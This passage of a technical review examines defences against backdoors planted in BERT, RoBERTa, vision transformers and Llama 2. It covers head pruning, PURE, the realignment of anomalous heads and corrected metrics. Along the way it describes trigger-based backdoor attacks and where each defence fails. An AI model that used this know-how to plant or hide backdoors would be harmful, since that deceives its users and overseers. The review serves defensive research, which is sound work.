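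The vision transformers lost much more of the backdoor than the BERT models did, and much less clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues describe the vision transformers' accuracy loss as close to zero and the BERT models' normal performance as partly damaged. They suggest that the method could become a defence for image models.

Both descriptions are somewhat generous. The vision transformers' error rate nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.4 percent on MNIST and from 5.1 to 9.9 percent on CIFAR-10. The BERT models lost about 20 points, which would make most review classifiers useless. After the removal, the trigger still succeeded 42 percent of the time on MNIST and 28 percent on CIFAR-10, although the paper concludes that the backdoor no longer works. A clean ten-class model with a 5 percent error rate would put about 0.6 percent of such images in the target class.

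The SST-2 average also understates the damage to models with hijacked heads, because it includes the quarter of models that had none to switch off. If those models lost no accuracy, removing about eight heads from each of the others lowered their clean accuracy by about 29 points on average.

### Repair or general damage

The BERT models moved towards 50 percent on both measures, the score expected from random guessing between two classes, so the removal may simply have broken them.

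A rough calculation shows how much of the result this could explain. Suppose that switching off the heads makes a model guess at random on a share g of all inputs, whether or not they contain the trigger, and changes nothing else. Then

g = (fall in clean accuracy) / (clean accuracy before − chance)

expected fall in ASR = g × (ASR before − chance)

where chance is 50 percent for two classes and 10 percent for ten.

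| Models | Share of guesses, g | Expected fall in ASR | Actual fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 50% | 23.4 | 27.2 |
| BERT, Yelp | 41% | 20.3 | 27.3 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 50% | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| ViT, MNIST | 4% | 3.6 | 55.4 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 4.9 | 68.2 |

Random guessing would explain three quarters to nine tenths of the fall in BERT, but less than a tenth of the fall in the vision transformers. This calculation is crude, because a broken model may favour one class instead of guessing evenly. But it suggests that the vision transformers lost the backdoor specifically, while the BERT models mostly lost the ability to classify anything.

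Another measurement supports the first half of that conclusion. In backdoored MNIST models, adding the trigger to an image greatly changed the model's internal vectors, as measured by centred kernel alignment. Switching off the hijacked heads made the vectors with and without the trigger much more similar. Lyu and colleagues show this only for MNIST, not for BERT.

The BERT result also casts doubt on the earlier study of drifting heads. If removing heads in that study also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points, much of the apparent improvement on triggered reviews came from guessing.

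### Redundancy as the explanation

Lyu and colleagues suggest that language models may have less redundancy than vision models, and leave the question for future work. As an account of BERT in general, this fits poorly with results from clean models. Michel and colleagues could remove up to 60 percent of BERT's heads, about 86, without a noticeable drop in performance on SST-2. Here, removing an average of six heads lowered performance on the same task by 22 points.

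The two results are compatible, because Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first. But removing heads at random usually does little harm too. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that pruning half of multilingual BERT's heads at random lowered its average accuracy on four language tasks by only 2 percent, much as in ordinary BERT. Any training after pruning would have reduced the loss, so the figure is only a loose guide. Still, BERT seems to have many more heads than it needs. The 20-point loss must have more to do with which heads Lyu and colleagues switched off, where those heads were, or how they were switched off.

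### The number and position of the heads

The number of heads removed cannot explain the contrast, because the MNIST models lost the most heads, about 22 each, and had the smallest fall in clean accuracy, while the SST-2 models lost the fewest heads and had the largest fall. The looser definition of a hijacked head cannot explain it either, because Lyu and colleagues used it for SST-2 as well as for the images, and the SST-2 models behaved like the other BERT models.

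The position of the heads could matter more. If a model's hijacked heads are concentrated in the last few layers, removing 13 of them may take out half of the attention in those layers. The obvious control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, repeat this with several random sets, and record both clean accuracy and ASR. Lyu and colleagues did not do this. If removing random heads also lowers BERT's clean accuracy by 20 points, the drop is due to the layers or the method of removal. If accuracy falls by only a few points, the hijacked heads are unusually important to the ordinary task.

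*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) shows why the comparison is needed. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text, switching off up to 10 percent of heads at random had little effect, but switching off a similar number chosen for their role in particular abilities did serious damage. Switching off more than 25 percent at random also caused a sharp decline. The hijacked heads may make up close to 25 percent of all heads on MNIST, but they make up far less on SST-2.

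### Tasks and classes

Switching off hijacked heads reduced clean accuracy more in the two-class BERT models than in the ten-class vision transformers, even though two-class models should be harder to damage. Correcting for the number of classes makes the difference larger. The BERT models kept 50 to 59 percent of their advantage over guessing, and the vision transformers kept 94 to 96 percent.

The number of classes explains part of the contrast in ASR. A model that guesses at random assigns half of the triggered reviews to the target class, but only a tenth of the triggered images, so destroying a model lowers its ASR much further when it has ten classes. As a share of the gap between the initial ASR and the ASR expected from guessing, the drop was 56 to 58 percent in BERT, 63 percent on MNIST and 80 percent on CIFAR-10. The advantage of the vision transformers is much smaller on this scale,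 and it nearly disappears on MNIST.

Accuracy on the image tasks may also be easier to preserve. Very simple classifiers can correctly classify most MNIST digits, so a vision transformer may need little of its attention for the task. This explanation is less plausible for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are varied. Pre-training is an unlikely explanation, because both the CIFAR-10 and MNIST models kept their accuracy, though only the CIFAR-10 models were pre-trained.

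To separate the effects of task and architecture, researchers could train vision transformers to distinguish two kinds of photograph and BERT models to sort texts into ten topics. They should also record the probability each model assigns to the right answer, which is a finer measure of damage than accuracy.

### A patch in an image and a word in a sentence

The image triggers always appeared in the same place, so a head could detect them by position alone. Most of an MNIST image is blank background, and a head that attends to a small mark there may contribute nothing to recognizing the digit, in which case switching it off would not hurt recognition. Nearly two thirds of the clean MNIST models had at least one head that met the definition of hijacked, which suggests that some heads attend to such marks even without a backdoor.

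The text triggers included ordinary words such as "completely", which is neutral by itself but strengthens the word after it in "completely dull". A head that already attends to such words could easily carry the backdoor while also helping the model judge sentiment, so pruning it could lower clean accuracy. The loss should be smaller when the trigger is a meaningless character. Equal numbers of the IMDB models had character, word and phrase triggers, so an easy first test would be to report the loss of clean accuracy separately for each type. Lyu and colleagues give only the combined average.

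Huang and colleagues showed, using visible patches and faint patterns, that the form of the trigger can matter even within one architecture. A better experiment would therefore test vision transformers with both kinds of trigger. If they lost 20 points of clean accuracy when the trigger was a faint pattern, the contrast with BERT would be mainly due to the difference in triggers.

### The way the heads were switched off

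The same instruction may have done different things to the two models. BERT normalises at the end of each step, and the vision transformer normalises at the start:

BERT: x becomes LN(x + f(x))

Vision transformer: x becomes x + f(LN(x))

Here x is a token's vector, f is the attention step or the feed-forward block, and LN is layer normalisation, which includes a learned scale and offset for each entry of the vector. If Lyu and colleagues treated the scales and offsets in a head's share of the vector as related to that head, setting them to zero in BERT would erase that share of the layer's output, including everything earlier layers had stored there. In a vision transformer, the earlier information would survive because x bypasses the normalisation.

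With 12 heads per layer, each head supplies 64 of the 768 entries. If the head were in BERT's last layer, switching it off would directly remove a twelfth of the [CLS] vector that the classifier receives.

This remains a serious possibility because the paper does not list which weights were set to zero, and in the earlier BERT study the researchers explicitly zeroed the matching part of the residual connection. Such deep cuts can also harm vision transformers, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues found with ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

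Repeating the experiment with ordinary head pruning, which removes only the head's own term from the sum, would settle this. A gentler option is to make the head attend equally to every token, as *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) did with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The head still passes on information but can no longer single out the trigger. In a 50-token text, a trigger that had received 90 percent of the head's attention would receive 2 percent. Doing this to individual heads in the layers that mattered most lowered the ASR by 38 to 60 percent.

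### Late layers matter more in BERT

Even an equal removal might hurt BERT more than a vision transformer, because of where BERT normalises. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) explains why in terms of how training adjusts the weights. In a model like BERT, the training signal for an early layer has to pass back through every later normalisation. Each one divides the signal by the spread of the vector, which is typically above 1, so the signal shrinks and the early layers learn less. When normalisation comes first, the signal reaches the early layers easily, but the running total x grows from layer to layer, so each late layer adds relatively little to it.

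Removing whole layers produced the expected pattern. In BERT-large, removing an early layer did much less harm on SQuAD than removing a late one. In Llama-2-7B, which normalises first, removing a late layer hardly affected accuracy on MMLU. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Li and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter language models that differed only in the position of the normalisation. The model that normalised last depended heavily on its last three layers, while the one that normalised first could lose almost any single layer after the first with negligible harm.

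Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, found a similar difference between two versions of BERT itself. When they randomly skipped about half of the layers during pre-training, the standard version became much worse, but a version that normalised first became only slightly worse.

The hijacked heads were mostly in the deeper layers of both architectures. If this explanation is right, switching them off would disable heads in the layers that BERT needs most and the vision transformer needs least. That would account for the greater harm to BERT without assuming that vision transformers have more spare heads overall. But the evidence comes from studies of whole layers in language models, not single heads in vision transformers.

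A version of BERT that normalises first would provide an unusually clean test. Researchers could give it the same reviews and triggers as standard BERT and switch off its hijacked heads in the same way. If it kept its clean accuracy, the position of the normalisation would be the main cause, and the difference between language and vision would matter little.

### Hijacked heads with ordinary work to do

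The hijacked heads in BERT may also be needed for sentiment classification. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Lyu, 2025), reports the share of each type of head that drifted to the trigger in the earlier BERT study. Among heads that normally focused on strongly positive or negative words, the share was 70 percent on IMDB, 80 percent on SST-2, 79 percent on Yelp and 86 percent on Amazon reviews. Among heads that normally focused on separators, it was 18 to 32 percent.

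The trigger thus hijacked most of the heads that attend to emotional words, which are presumably among the most useful for judging a review. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a course report on 189 IMDB models, found such heads in about 94 percent of the clean models and the same share of the backdoored ones. So the backdoor seems to have taken over heads that BERT would have had anyway.

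Separator heads were still the largest group of drifting heads, and switching them off should have been harmless if they were idle. The 20-point loss means that some separator heads were useful, or that most of the damage came from switching off the heads for emotional words or from the method of removal. The August paper does not divide the hijacked heads by type, so its results don't show which explanation is right. It also does not examine what the hijacked heads in vision transformers do with ordinary images.

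Researchers could use clean models to test directly whether the trigger had captured heads that were important to the model's ordinary work. All the BERT models started from the same pre-trained weights, so a head in a given position should have a broadly similar role in each. They could take clean models trained on the same reviews, switch off the heads in the positions hijacked in the backdoored models, and compare the loss with that from switching off random heads in the same layers. A much larger loss from the hijacked positions would show that the trigger had captured important heads.

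### No replication so far

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. Lyu's thesis includes the earlier BERT study and lists the August paper among the author's publications, but it has no chapter on the comparison with vision transformers. The future work it proposes is on other subjects, such as triggers based on abstract visual concepts.

Other researchers have continued to study one kind of model at a time. Huang and colleagues measured attention in vision transformers without removing any heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* covers only language models, and its method adjusts suspicious heads to resemble safe ones instead of switching them off.

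Some of the missing controls would be easy to run. Lyu and colleagues said they would share their backdoored BERT models and vision transformers, and switching off random heads in those models requires no new training.

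## Pruning BERT's heads without knowing the trigger

Lyu and colleagues found hijacked heads by giving the model the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspect copy of BERT doesn't know the trigger, so they have to find the same heads using clean text, which doesn't activate the backdoor. PURE, a method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024 for this situation, prunes heads that spread their attention widely on clean text, then retrains the model with a penalty on concentrated attention. It removes most rare-word backdoors from BERT, but the pruning step is much less reliable than the penalty.

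### Hijacked heads that look unfocused on clean text

In a pilot experiment, Zhao and colleagues planted a rare-word backdoor in BERT-base using IMDB film reviews, fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB reviews, and examined how the [CLS] token divided its attention. In one example sentence, the trigger "bb" received over 90 percent of that attention in five of the last layer's 12 heads.

To compare heads across many texts, they used the variance of the attention weights:

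Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens and aⱼ is the weight that [CLS] gives to token j. The weights add up to 1, so their average is 1/n. The variance is 0 if every token gets the same weight and 1/n if one token gets all the weight. In a ten-token text, a head that puts 0.9 on one token and splits the rest equally among the other nine has a variance of 0.079, close to the maximum of 0.1.

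Over 2,000 texts, the sixth head of the last layer had an average variance below 0.0005 on clean reviews and above 0.0035 on reviews with the trigger. The maximum possible for these 256-token texts was 0.0039, so the head spread its attention widely on clean reviews but put nearly all of it on one token when the trigger was present. Four other heads in the layer behaved similarly. Zhao and colleagues concluded that removing the heads with the lowest variance on clean text should remove many of the hijacked ones.

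This evidence comes from one model and one kind of trigger. The variance score is also evidently a rough guide, since a head can spread its attention widely on clean text without having anything to do with a backdoor, and some hijacked heads concentrate their attention on clean text. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the eleventh head of the last layer, which attended mainly to "bad" in a clean sentence and to "bb" once the trigger was there. They also list this head among those with low variance on clean text, which is possible because the variance is an average and the example is a single sentence.

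Separator heads are a bigger worry. In the earlier study, more than half of the drifting heads in IMDB models normally focused on separators such as [SEP]. If [CLS] also puts most of its attention on a separator in these heads, they have high variance on clean text, and PURE would remove them late or not at all.

### Pruning and then retraining

PURE has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean training data to get a classifier.
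2. Compute each head's average [CLS] variance on clean validation texts.
3. Remove the head with the lowest variance, then the next lowest, and so on until validation accuracy falls below 85 percent.
4. Return to the suspect model as downloaded and remove the same heads from it.
5. Fine-tune this pruned model on the clean training data, with an added penalty on concentrated attention.

PURE removes a head by zeroing its attention weights and the matching values in the skip connection. Lyu and colleagues badly damaged their BERT models with a similarly deep cut. PURE retrains the model afterward, which may allow the remaining weights to compensate for the damage.

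The penalty in the last step is

μ Σₗ λₗ Σₕ ‖aₗₕ‖

where aₗₕ is the list of weights that [CLS] gives to the tokens in head h of layer l, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. For a text of 25 tokens, this length is 0.2 if the attention is even and 1 if it all goes to one token. The factor λₗ makes the penalty stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance, and μ sets the overall strength.

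Both halves of PURE use the same quantity, because

‖a‖² = 1/n + (n − 1) Var

Pruning removes heads whose variance on clean text is low, and the penalty then lowers the variance of the remaining heads. These steps conflict less than they seem to, because they are meant for different hijacked heads. Pruning is meant to deal with heads that spread their attention on clean text but would fix on a trigger. Such heads incur little penalty, so retraining is unlikely to change them much. The penalty is meant to deal with hijacked heads that also concentrate on ordinary words.

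The whole procedure took about 2,000 seconds on one graphics card, roughly twice as long as plain fine-tuning.

### Results on three models

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The defender always fine-tuned on SST-2, while the attacker had poisoned the model using IMDB, Yelp or SST-2. The SST-2 case is the hardest to defend against because the attacker knows the defender's data. The table shows the label flip rate (LFR) after plain fine-tuning and after PURE, averaged over five runs.

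| Model | Attack | Poisoned on IMDB | Poisoned on Yelp | Poisoned on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BadNets | 83.18 to 9.53 | 98.97 to 9.53 | 100 to 14.63 |
| BERT | RIPPLe | 97.38 to 11.92 | 100 to 11.63 | 99.95 to 10.47 |
| BERT | LWP | 98.27 to 14.57 | 99.77 to 16.87 | 100 to 71.07 |
| RoBERTa | BadNets | 56.40 to 8.36 | 77.19 to 7.99 | 99.81 to 8.92 |
| RoBERTa | RIPPLe | 62.74 to 11.23 | 98.43 to 13.54 | 97.32 to 11.21 |
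| RoBERTa | LWP | 18.13 to 18.73 | 99.57 to 15.28 | 96.77 to 57.80 |
| DistilBERT | BadNets | 99.58 to 12.52 | 99.86 to 15.28 | 100 to 18.74 |
| DistilBERT | RIPPLe | 98.19 to 14.39 | 100 to 14.97 | 100 to 12.39 |
| DistilBERT | LWP | 97.84 to 18.64 | 99.95 to 36.16 | 100 to 76.21 |

These reductions are large, and clean accuracy was never more than 2.8 points below that of plain fine-tuning. The BadNets and RIPPLe backdoors are almost gone from BERT. An unpoisoned BERT model had an LFR of 8.27 percent when Zhao and colleagues inserted the rare words, and 10.28 percent after going through PURE, so an LFR near 10 percent means there is almost no backdoor effect left to remove.

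PURE did poorly against LWP, the attack that plants the backdoor in every layer, when the attacker had poisoned the model on SST-2. In all three models, the trigger still flipped the predictions for more than half of the reviews containing it. In RoBERTa poisoned on IMDB, plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the LWP backdoor, and PURE did not improve on that.

Two simpler defences were less consistent. Against BadNets planted in BERT with SST-2, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate left an LFR of 99.06 percent. Maximum-entropy fine-tuning (MEFT), which first trains the model towards uniform predictions and then fine-tunes it as usual, left an LFR of 86.36 percent.

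### How much pruning contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two parts of PURE separately on BERT. In one test, they removed the same kind of heads and retrained without the penalty, and in the other, they kept all the heads and applied only the penalty. The table shows average LFRs with standard deviations over five runs.

| Attack | Poisoned on | Pruning alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
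| BadNets | IMDB | 34.91 ± 35.01 | 9.72 ± 1.74 | 9.53 ± 0.87 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 52.94 ± 41.89 | 10.33 ± 0.63 | 9.53 ± 0.44 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 46.45 ± 26.23 | 14.25 ± 0.64 | 14.63 ± 1.55 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 57.48 ± 22.26 | 11.36 ± 0.43 | 11.92 ± 0.57 |
| RIPPLe | Yelp | 15.51 ± 7.04 | 11.16 ± 0.76 | 11.63 ± 1.52 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 25.70 ± 9.34 | 11.35 ± 0.36 | 10.47 ± 1.15 |
| LWP | IMDB | 21.07 ± 18.83 | 83.55 ± 5.33 | 14.57 ± 3.13 |
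| LWP | Yelp | 61.82 ± 19.72 | 53.51 ± 13.72 | 16.87 ± 2.23 |
| LWP | SST-2 | 97.76 ± 2.50 | 100 ± 0 | 71.07 ± 3.32 |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, the penalty alone did about as well as the penalty and pruning together, so PURE's success against these attacks is not evidence that their backdoors are located in a few removable heads.

Pruning alone was also unpredictable. A standard deviation of 42 around an average of 53 is close to the largest possible for a percentage, so some runs must have removed nearly all of the BadNets backdoor and others very little. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Prasanna and colleagues had found that such small differences change which of BERT's heads survive pruning, and something similar may have happened here. A defender would run the method once and could not tell which outcome it had produced.

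The LWP results are the strongest evidence for pruning. When the attacker had used IMDB or Yelp, neither pruning nor the penalty was dependable alone, but together they reduced the LFR to 15 to 17 percent. The penalty alone reduced clean accuracy to 86 or 87 percent in the LWP experiments. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the low-variance heads are still present, the penalty becomes stronger in the layers containing them and makes attention too even for the model to pick out the words that matter. When the attacker had used SST-2, pruning alone left the LWP backdoor practically intact.

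The order reversed for HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, which use a sentence structure and a writing style as triggers, with pruning now doing better than the penalty. Plain fine-tuning left LFRs of 41.73 and 35.37 percent. Pruning alone lowered these to 35.56 and 27.43 percent, while the penalty alone lowered them only to 40.05 and 34.02 percent. This is plausible because a penalty against focusing on one token should do little when the trigger isn't a token.

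Like the experiment of Lyu and colleagues, the ablation includes no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it doesn't show whether low variance identifies the backdoor.

### When to stop pruning

PURE stops pruning heads when validation accuracy drops below 85 percent. A BERT classifier on SST-2 starts at about 92 percent, so it can lose roughly seven points, most of which retraining recovers. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many heads PURE removed.

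They also tried thresholds from 95 down to 55 percent, using pruning alone. Lower thresholds removed more heads, which tended to reduce the LFR but could also reduce clean accuracy. Finding the best balance requires measuring the LFR, which requires the trigger. Without it, a real defender can measure how much accuracy falls as more heads are pruned, but not how much of the backdoor is removed.

A fixed threshold also doesn't transfer to other tasks. BERT-base scores about 84 percent on MNLI with all its heads, so PURE's 85 percent threshold would stop the pruning after the first head. On a task where the model starts at 98 percent, the same threshold would permit a 13-point loss. Limiting the drop from the starting accuracy avoids this problem. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* used such a limit, four points, when it ran an older defence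 that prunes neurons, but kept the fixed threshold for PURE.

### Six other ways to choose the heads

Chapagain and colleagues kept the framework of pruning on clean data and retraining, and varied the choice of heads:

- **Gradient-based pruning** removes heads for which the loss has the smallest gradient with respect to the key weights. It stops at 85 percent accuracy and restores the most important heads from the last step.
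- **Layer-wise pruning** removes the lowest-variance heads in each layer, from 20 percent of them in early layers to 80 percent in late ones.
- **Gradient-based pruning with sparsification** adds a penalty on the size of the weights during training.
- **Randomized pruning** removes random heads to make several pruned models and combines them.
- **Reinforcement-learning pruning** usually removes the head with the lowest score but sometimes picks one at random. Its formula is close to PURE's rule with occasional random choices.
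- **Bayesian pruning** switches parts of the model off at random many times, measures how much each head varies, and removes the steadiest heads.

They tested these on BERT with HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, both planted through SST-2.

| Method | HiddenKiller: accuracy | HiddenKiller: LFR | StyleBkd: accuracy | StyleBkd: LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.94 | 41.73 ± 3.97 | 92.26 | 35.37 ± 2.05 |
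| Higher learning rate | 91.53 | 33.35 ± 3.86 | 91.29 | 28.22 ± 3.82 |
| MEFT | 91.42 | 49.16 ± 3.10 | 91.69 | 29.77 ± 5.59 |
| PURE | 91.55 | 34.53 ± 0.91 | 91.67 | 29.53 ± 2.16 |
| Gradient-based | 91.61 | 31.71 ± 0.85 | 91.32 | 30.29 ± 1.36 |
| Layer-wise | 92.55 | 37.35 ± 0.78 | 92.53 | 33.01 ± 2.39 |
| Gradient-based, sparsified | 92.69 | 33.62 ± 1.90 | 90.96 | 31.56 ± 2.85 |
| Randomized | 92.42 | 37.54 ± 2.50 | 92.60 | 32.31 ± 4.34 |
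| Reinforcement learning | 92.70 | 35.54 ± 1.99 | 92.83 | 28.11 ± 1.52 |
| Bayesian | 92.61 | 37.37 ± 1.37 | 92.59 | 29.52 ± 1.25 |

Gradient-based pruning did best against HiddenKiller, and reinforcement learning did best against StyleBkd. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use these results to choose between them. Raising the learning rate without removing any heads came within two points of the best method in both cases.

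Randomized pruning is the closest substitute for the missing control. Against HiddenKiller, it did about as well as layer-wise variance pruning and Bayesian pruning. The comparison is loose, because randomized pruning combines several models, which may itself help, but it provides no evidence that the low-variance heads are the ones that carry this backdoor. Gradient-based pruning, however, beat randomized pruning by about six points.

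The top four rows are almost certainly copied from Zhao and colleagues, since all 16 averages and all but one of the standard deviations are identical. But the two papers describe the test data differently. Zhao and colleagues used 6,730 sentences for validation and 872 for testing, while Chapagain and colleagues state that they tested on the 6,730 and validated on the 872. This may be a mistake in the description. If it is accurate, the upper and lower halves of the table come from different tests, which could explain why most of the pruned models scored higher on clean text than the unpruned ones.

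The differences are small in any case. About half of the 872 test sentences are negative, so the 2.8-point gap between gradient-based pruning and PURE amounts to about 12 sentences.

### Subtracting the errors of a clean model

Attacks that rewrite the sentence have a high baseline flip rate, so an LFR above 30 percent does not necessarily mean the defence failed. Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of 25.47 percent for HiddenKiller on a BERT model that had never been poisoned, almost exactly what Shen and colleagues had found.

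Shen and colleagues proposed a simple correction, the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of a never-poisoned model|

Both rates come from the same triggered test set. For HiddenKiller, the correction using the LFR gives an excess of 41.73 − 25.47 = 16.26 points after plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore removed most of the backdoor before any head was pruned.

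After PURE, the poisoned model's LFR is 34.53 percent, which is 34.53 − 25.47 = 9.06 points above the never-poisoned model's ordinary LFR. But PURE also changes how a clean model handles the rewritten sentences. When Zhao and colleagues applied PURE to the never-poisoned model, its LFR rose to 30.28 percent. Using that baseline leaves only 34.53 − 30.28 = 4.25 points for the backdoor to explain.

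The second comparison is the right test of whether the backdoor is gone, because the two models differ only in the poisoning. It makes PURE look considerably more effective. PURE cut the raw LFR by 17 percent, from 41.73 to 34.53, but it cut the corrected excess by 74 percent, from 16.26 to 4.25.

Gradient-based pruning has a better raw figure than PURE, at 31.71 percent, but their ranking by excess over a clean model's errors is unknown because Chapagain and colleagues did not run their methods on a never-poisoned model. The excess is 6.24 points, worse than PURE's, if pruning leaves the clean model's errors at 25.47 percent, and 1.43 points, better than PURE's, if it raises them to 30.28 percent as PURE did. If they also used a different test set, the borrowed baseline is only approximate.

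The same correction is possible for all four defences that Zhao and colleagues tested on a clean model.

| Attack | Defence | LFR, backdoored model | LFR, never-poisoned model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenKiller | Plain fine-tuning | 41.73 | 25.47 | 16.26 |
| HiddenKiller | Higher learning rate | 33.35 | 25.42 | 7.93 |
| HiddenKiller | MEFT | 49.16 | 27.52 | 21.64 |
| HiddenKiller | PURE | 34.53 | 30.28 | 4.25 |
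| StyleBkd | Plain fine-tuning | 35.37 | 17.80 | 17.57 |
| StyleBkd | Higher learning rate | 28.22 | 19.49 | 8.73 |
| StyleBkd | MEFT | 29.77 | 20.42 | 9.35 |
| StyleBkd | PURE | 29.53 | 23.22 | 6.31 |

PURE has the smallest excess for both attacks, although the higher learning rate gives a lower raw LFR. These rates have standard deviations of up to 5.6 points, so PURE's lead is uncertain.

A small excess also doesn't make a classifier safe, because it measures only what is left of the backdoor. What an attacker can still achieve by rewriting text is measured by the raw LFR. PURE's excess is low partly because PURE makes clean models worse at classifying rewritten sentences, by about five points for both attacks. The higher learning rate lets slightly fewer hostile inputs through than PURE does.

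Borrowing a baseline from another experiment can make the correction meaningless. Subtracting the 79.98 percent that Shen and colleagues measured for the Bible style from the 35.37 percent in the table would give −44.61. Because the formula takes the absolute value, this would look like a strong attack. The baseline also varies by task. For HiddenKiller, Shen and colleagues measured only 6.02 percent on AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics.

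### Realigning heads instead of removing them

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, published in final form in 2026, keeps every head and tries to change the suspicious ones. It starts from the observation that a trigger makes the heads' attention patterns more similar. The researchers planted three backdoors in Llama 2 and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of heads' attention to the prompt as the model generated its answer. The table shows the 99th percentile, which only the most similar 1 percent of pairs exceeded.

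| Input | BadNets | HiddenKiller | CBA (several triggers combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9149 | 0.8854 | 0.9298 |
| Triggered | 0.9921 | 0.9717 | 0.9954 |

The rise under HiddenKiller is interesting because that trigger has no single word for the heads to share. But the table doesn't include a never-poisoned model reading the same triggered text, so some of the rise may come from the rewritten sentences rather than the backdoor, as some of the flipped labels do.

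The defence gives each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − α) × (relative importance)]

Relative importance is the head's gradient score divided by the largest such score in the model, and α was 0.7. A head counts as suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.95 and a relative importance of 0.5 has S = 1 − (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.185, so it counts as suspicious.

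This formula is more likely to flag a head with higher importance. Of two heads with a similarity of 0.95, the method flags the one with an importance of 0.5 but not the one with 0.1. This makes sense if the gradients come from a triggered input, where an important head helps produce the attacker's answer. On clean text, the method would flag heads that the ordinary task needs. No head with a similarity above 0.43 can qualify as safe.

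The method then trains the suspicious heads to reproduce the average attention pattern of the safe heads, which stay frozen. Afterward, it fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times higher for safe heads than for suspicious ones, so that the suspicious heads change little. It can repeat the cycle if the result is unsatisfactory.

In the deployment the paper describes, the system monitors incoming texts for unusually similar attention and uses the suspicious text to find the heads to prune. The defender does not need to know which part of that text is the trigger, but cannot respond until an attack arrives. PURE uses only clean text and can run before the model goes into service.

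### Results against PURE

The researchers compared the two methods on BERT and Llama2-7B, using SST-2 and AG News. They tested five attacks: BadNets, HiddenKiller, one that substitutes synonyms, one that adds exclamatory sentences and one that has a chatbot rewrite the text. The table shows results averaged over all five.

| Model and task | ASR undefended | ASR, PURE | ASR, realignment | Accuracy undefended | Accuracy, PURE | Accuracy, realignment |
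|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 94.2 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.7 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama2-7B, SST-2 | 86.2 | 35.4 | 22.1 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama2-7B, AG News | 79.6 | 41.5 | 25.9 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

Realignment left a lower attack success rate (ASR) than PURE in all 20 combinations of model, task and attack. For HiddenKiller on BERT, the ASR was 15.66 percent with realignment and 35.26 percent with PURE on SST-2, and 11.35 and 33.65 percent respectively on AG News. The AG News result is more convincing because, if the baseline there is near the 6 percent that Shen and colleagues measured, PURE left a substantial part of the backdoor and realignment left little.

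The SST-2 result is hard to judge without a never-poisoned model for comparison. The ASR of 15.66 percent is well below the 25.47 percent baseline of Zhao and colleagues, but the attacker's target was "negative" in this experiment and "positive" in theirs, and a model's error rate on rewritten sentences can differ greatly between the two classes. The paper attributes PURE's weakness against sentence-level triggers to their more dispersed attention. For SST-2, baseline errors explain the result at least as well, given how little excess over the baseline Zhao and colleagues found.

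The Llama comparison is probably unfair to PURE. The stated stopping threshold was 85 percent accuracy, and the undefended model was already below that in eight of the ten Llama experiments. Unless the researchers adjusted the threshold, PURE would have stopped after removing a single head. Llama also has no [CLS] token, and the paper doesn't explain which attention weights took its place in PURE's variance score.

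### Why the undefended rates differ so much

For HiddenKiller on BERT and SST-2, the undefended ASR in this paper is 94.16 percent, while Zhao and colleagues start their comparison from 41.73 percent for the same attack. The two figures come from different stages of a model's lifecycle.

Zhao and colleagues measured the LFR after the defender had fine-tuned the poisoned model for three passes through about 60,000 clean sentences. The realignment paper doesn't define its undefended model exactly, but its figures fit a model tested straight after poisoning, for which Shen and colleagues found an LFR of 98.18 percent. The realignment paper's ablation also supports this reading, since fine-tuning on clean examples without realignment lowered the LFR from 94.16 to 67.34 percent. That fine-tuning used few examples and held back the suspicious heads, so it should have removed less of the backdoor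 than the full fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues.

PURE's effect therefore appears very different in the two papers. It lowers the rate by 59 points in one and by 7 in the other, but the final rates are nearly the same, at 35.26 and 34.53 percent. Most of the 59-point drop may come from the clean fine-tuning that PURE includes. A pruning defence should be compared with the same amount of fine-tuning without pruning, so that the effect of fine-tuning is not attributed to pruning.

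### The cost in clean accuracy

The ablation also tested realignment without the fine-tuning that normally follows. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2.

| Attack | Accuracy: undefended | Accuracy: realignment alone | Accuracy: full method | ASR: fine-tuning alone | ASR: realignment alone | ASR: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.65 | 83.39 | 91.09 | 53.37 | 18.36 | 11.23 |
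| HiddenKiller | 89.33 | 81.06 | 90.03 | 67.34 | 14.96 | 15.66 |

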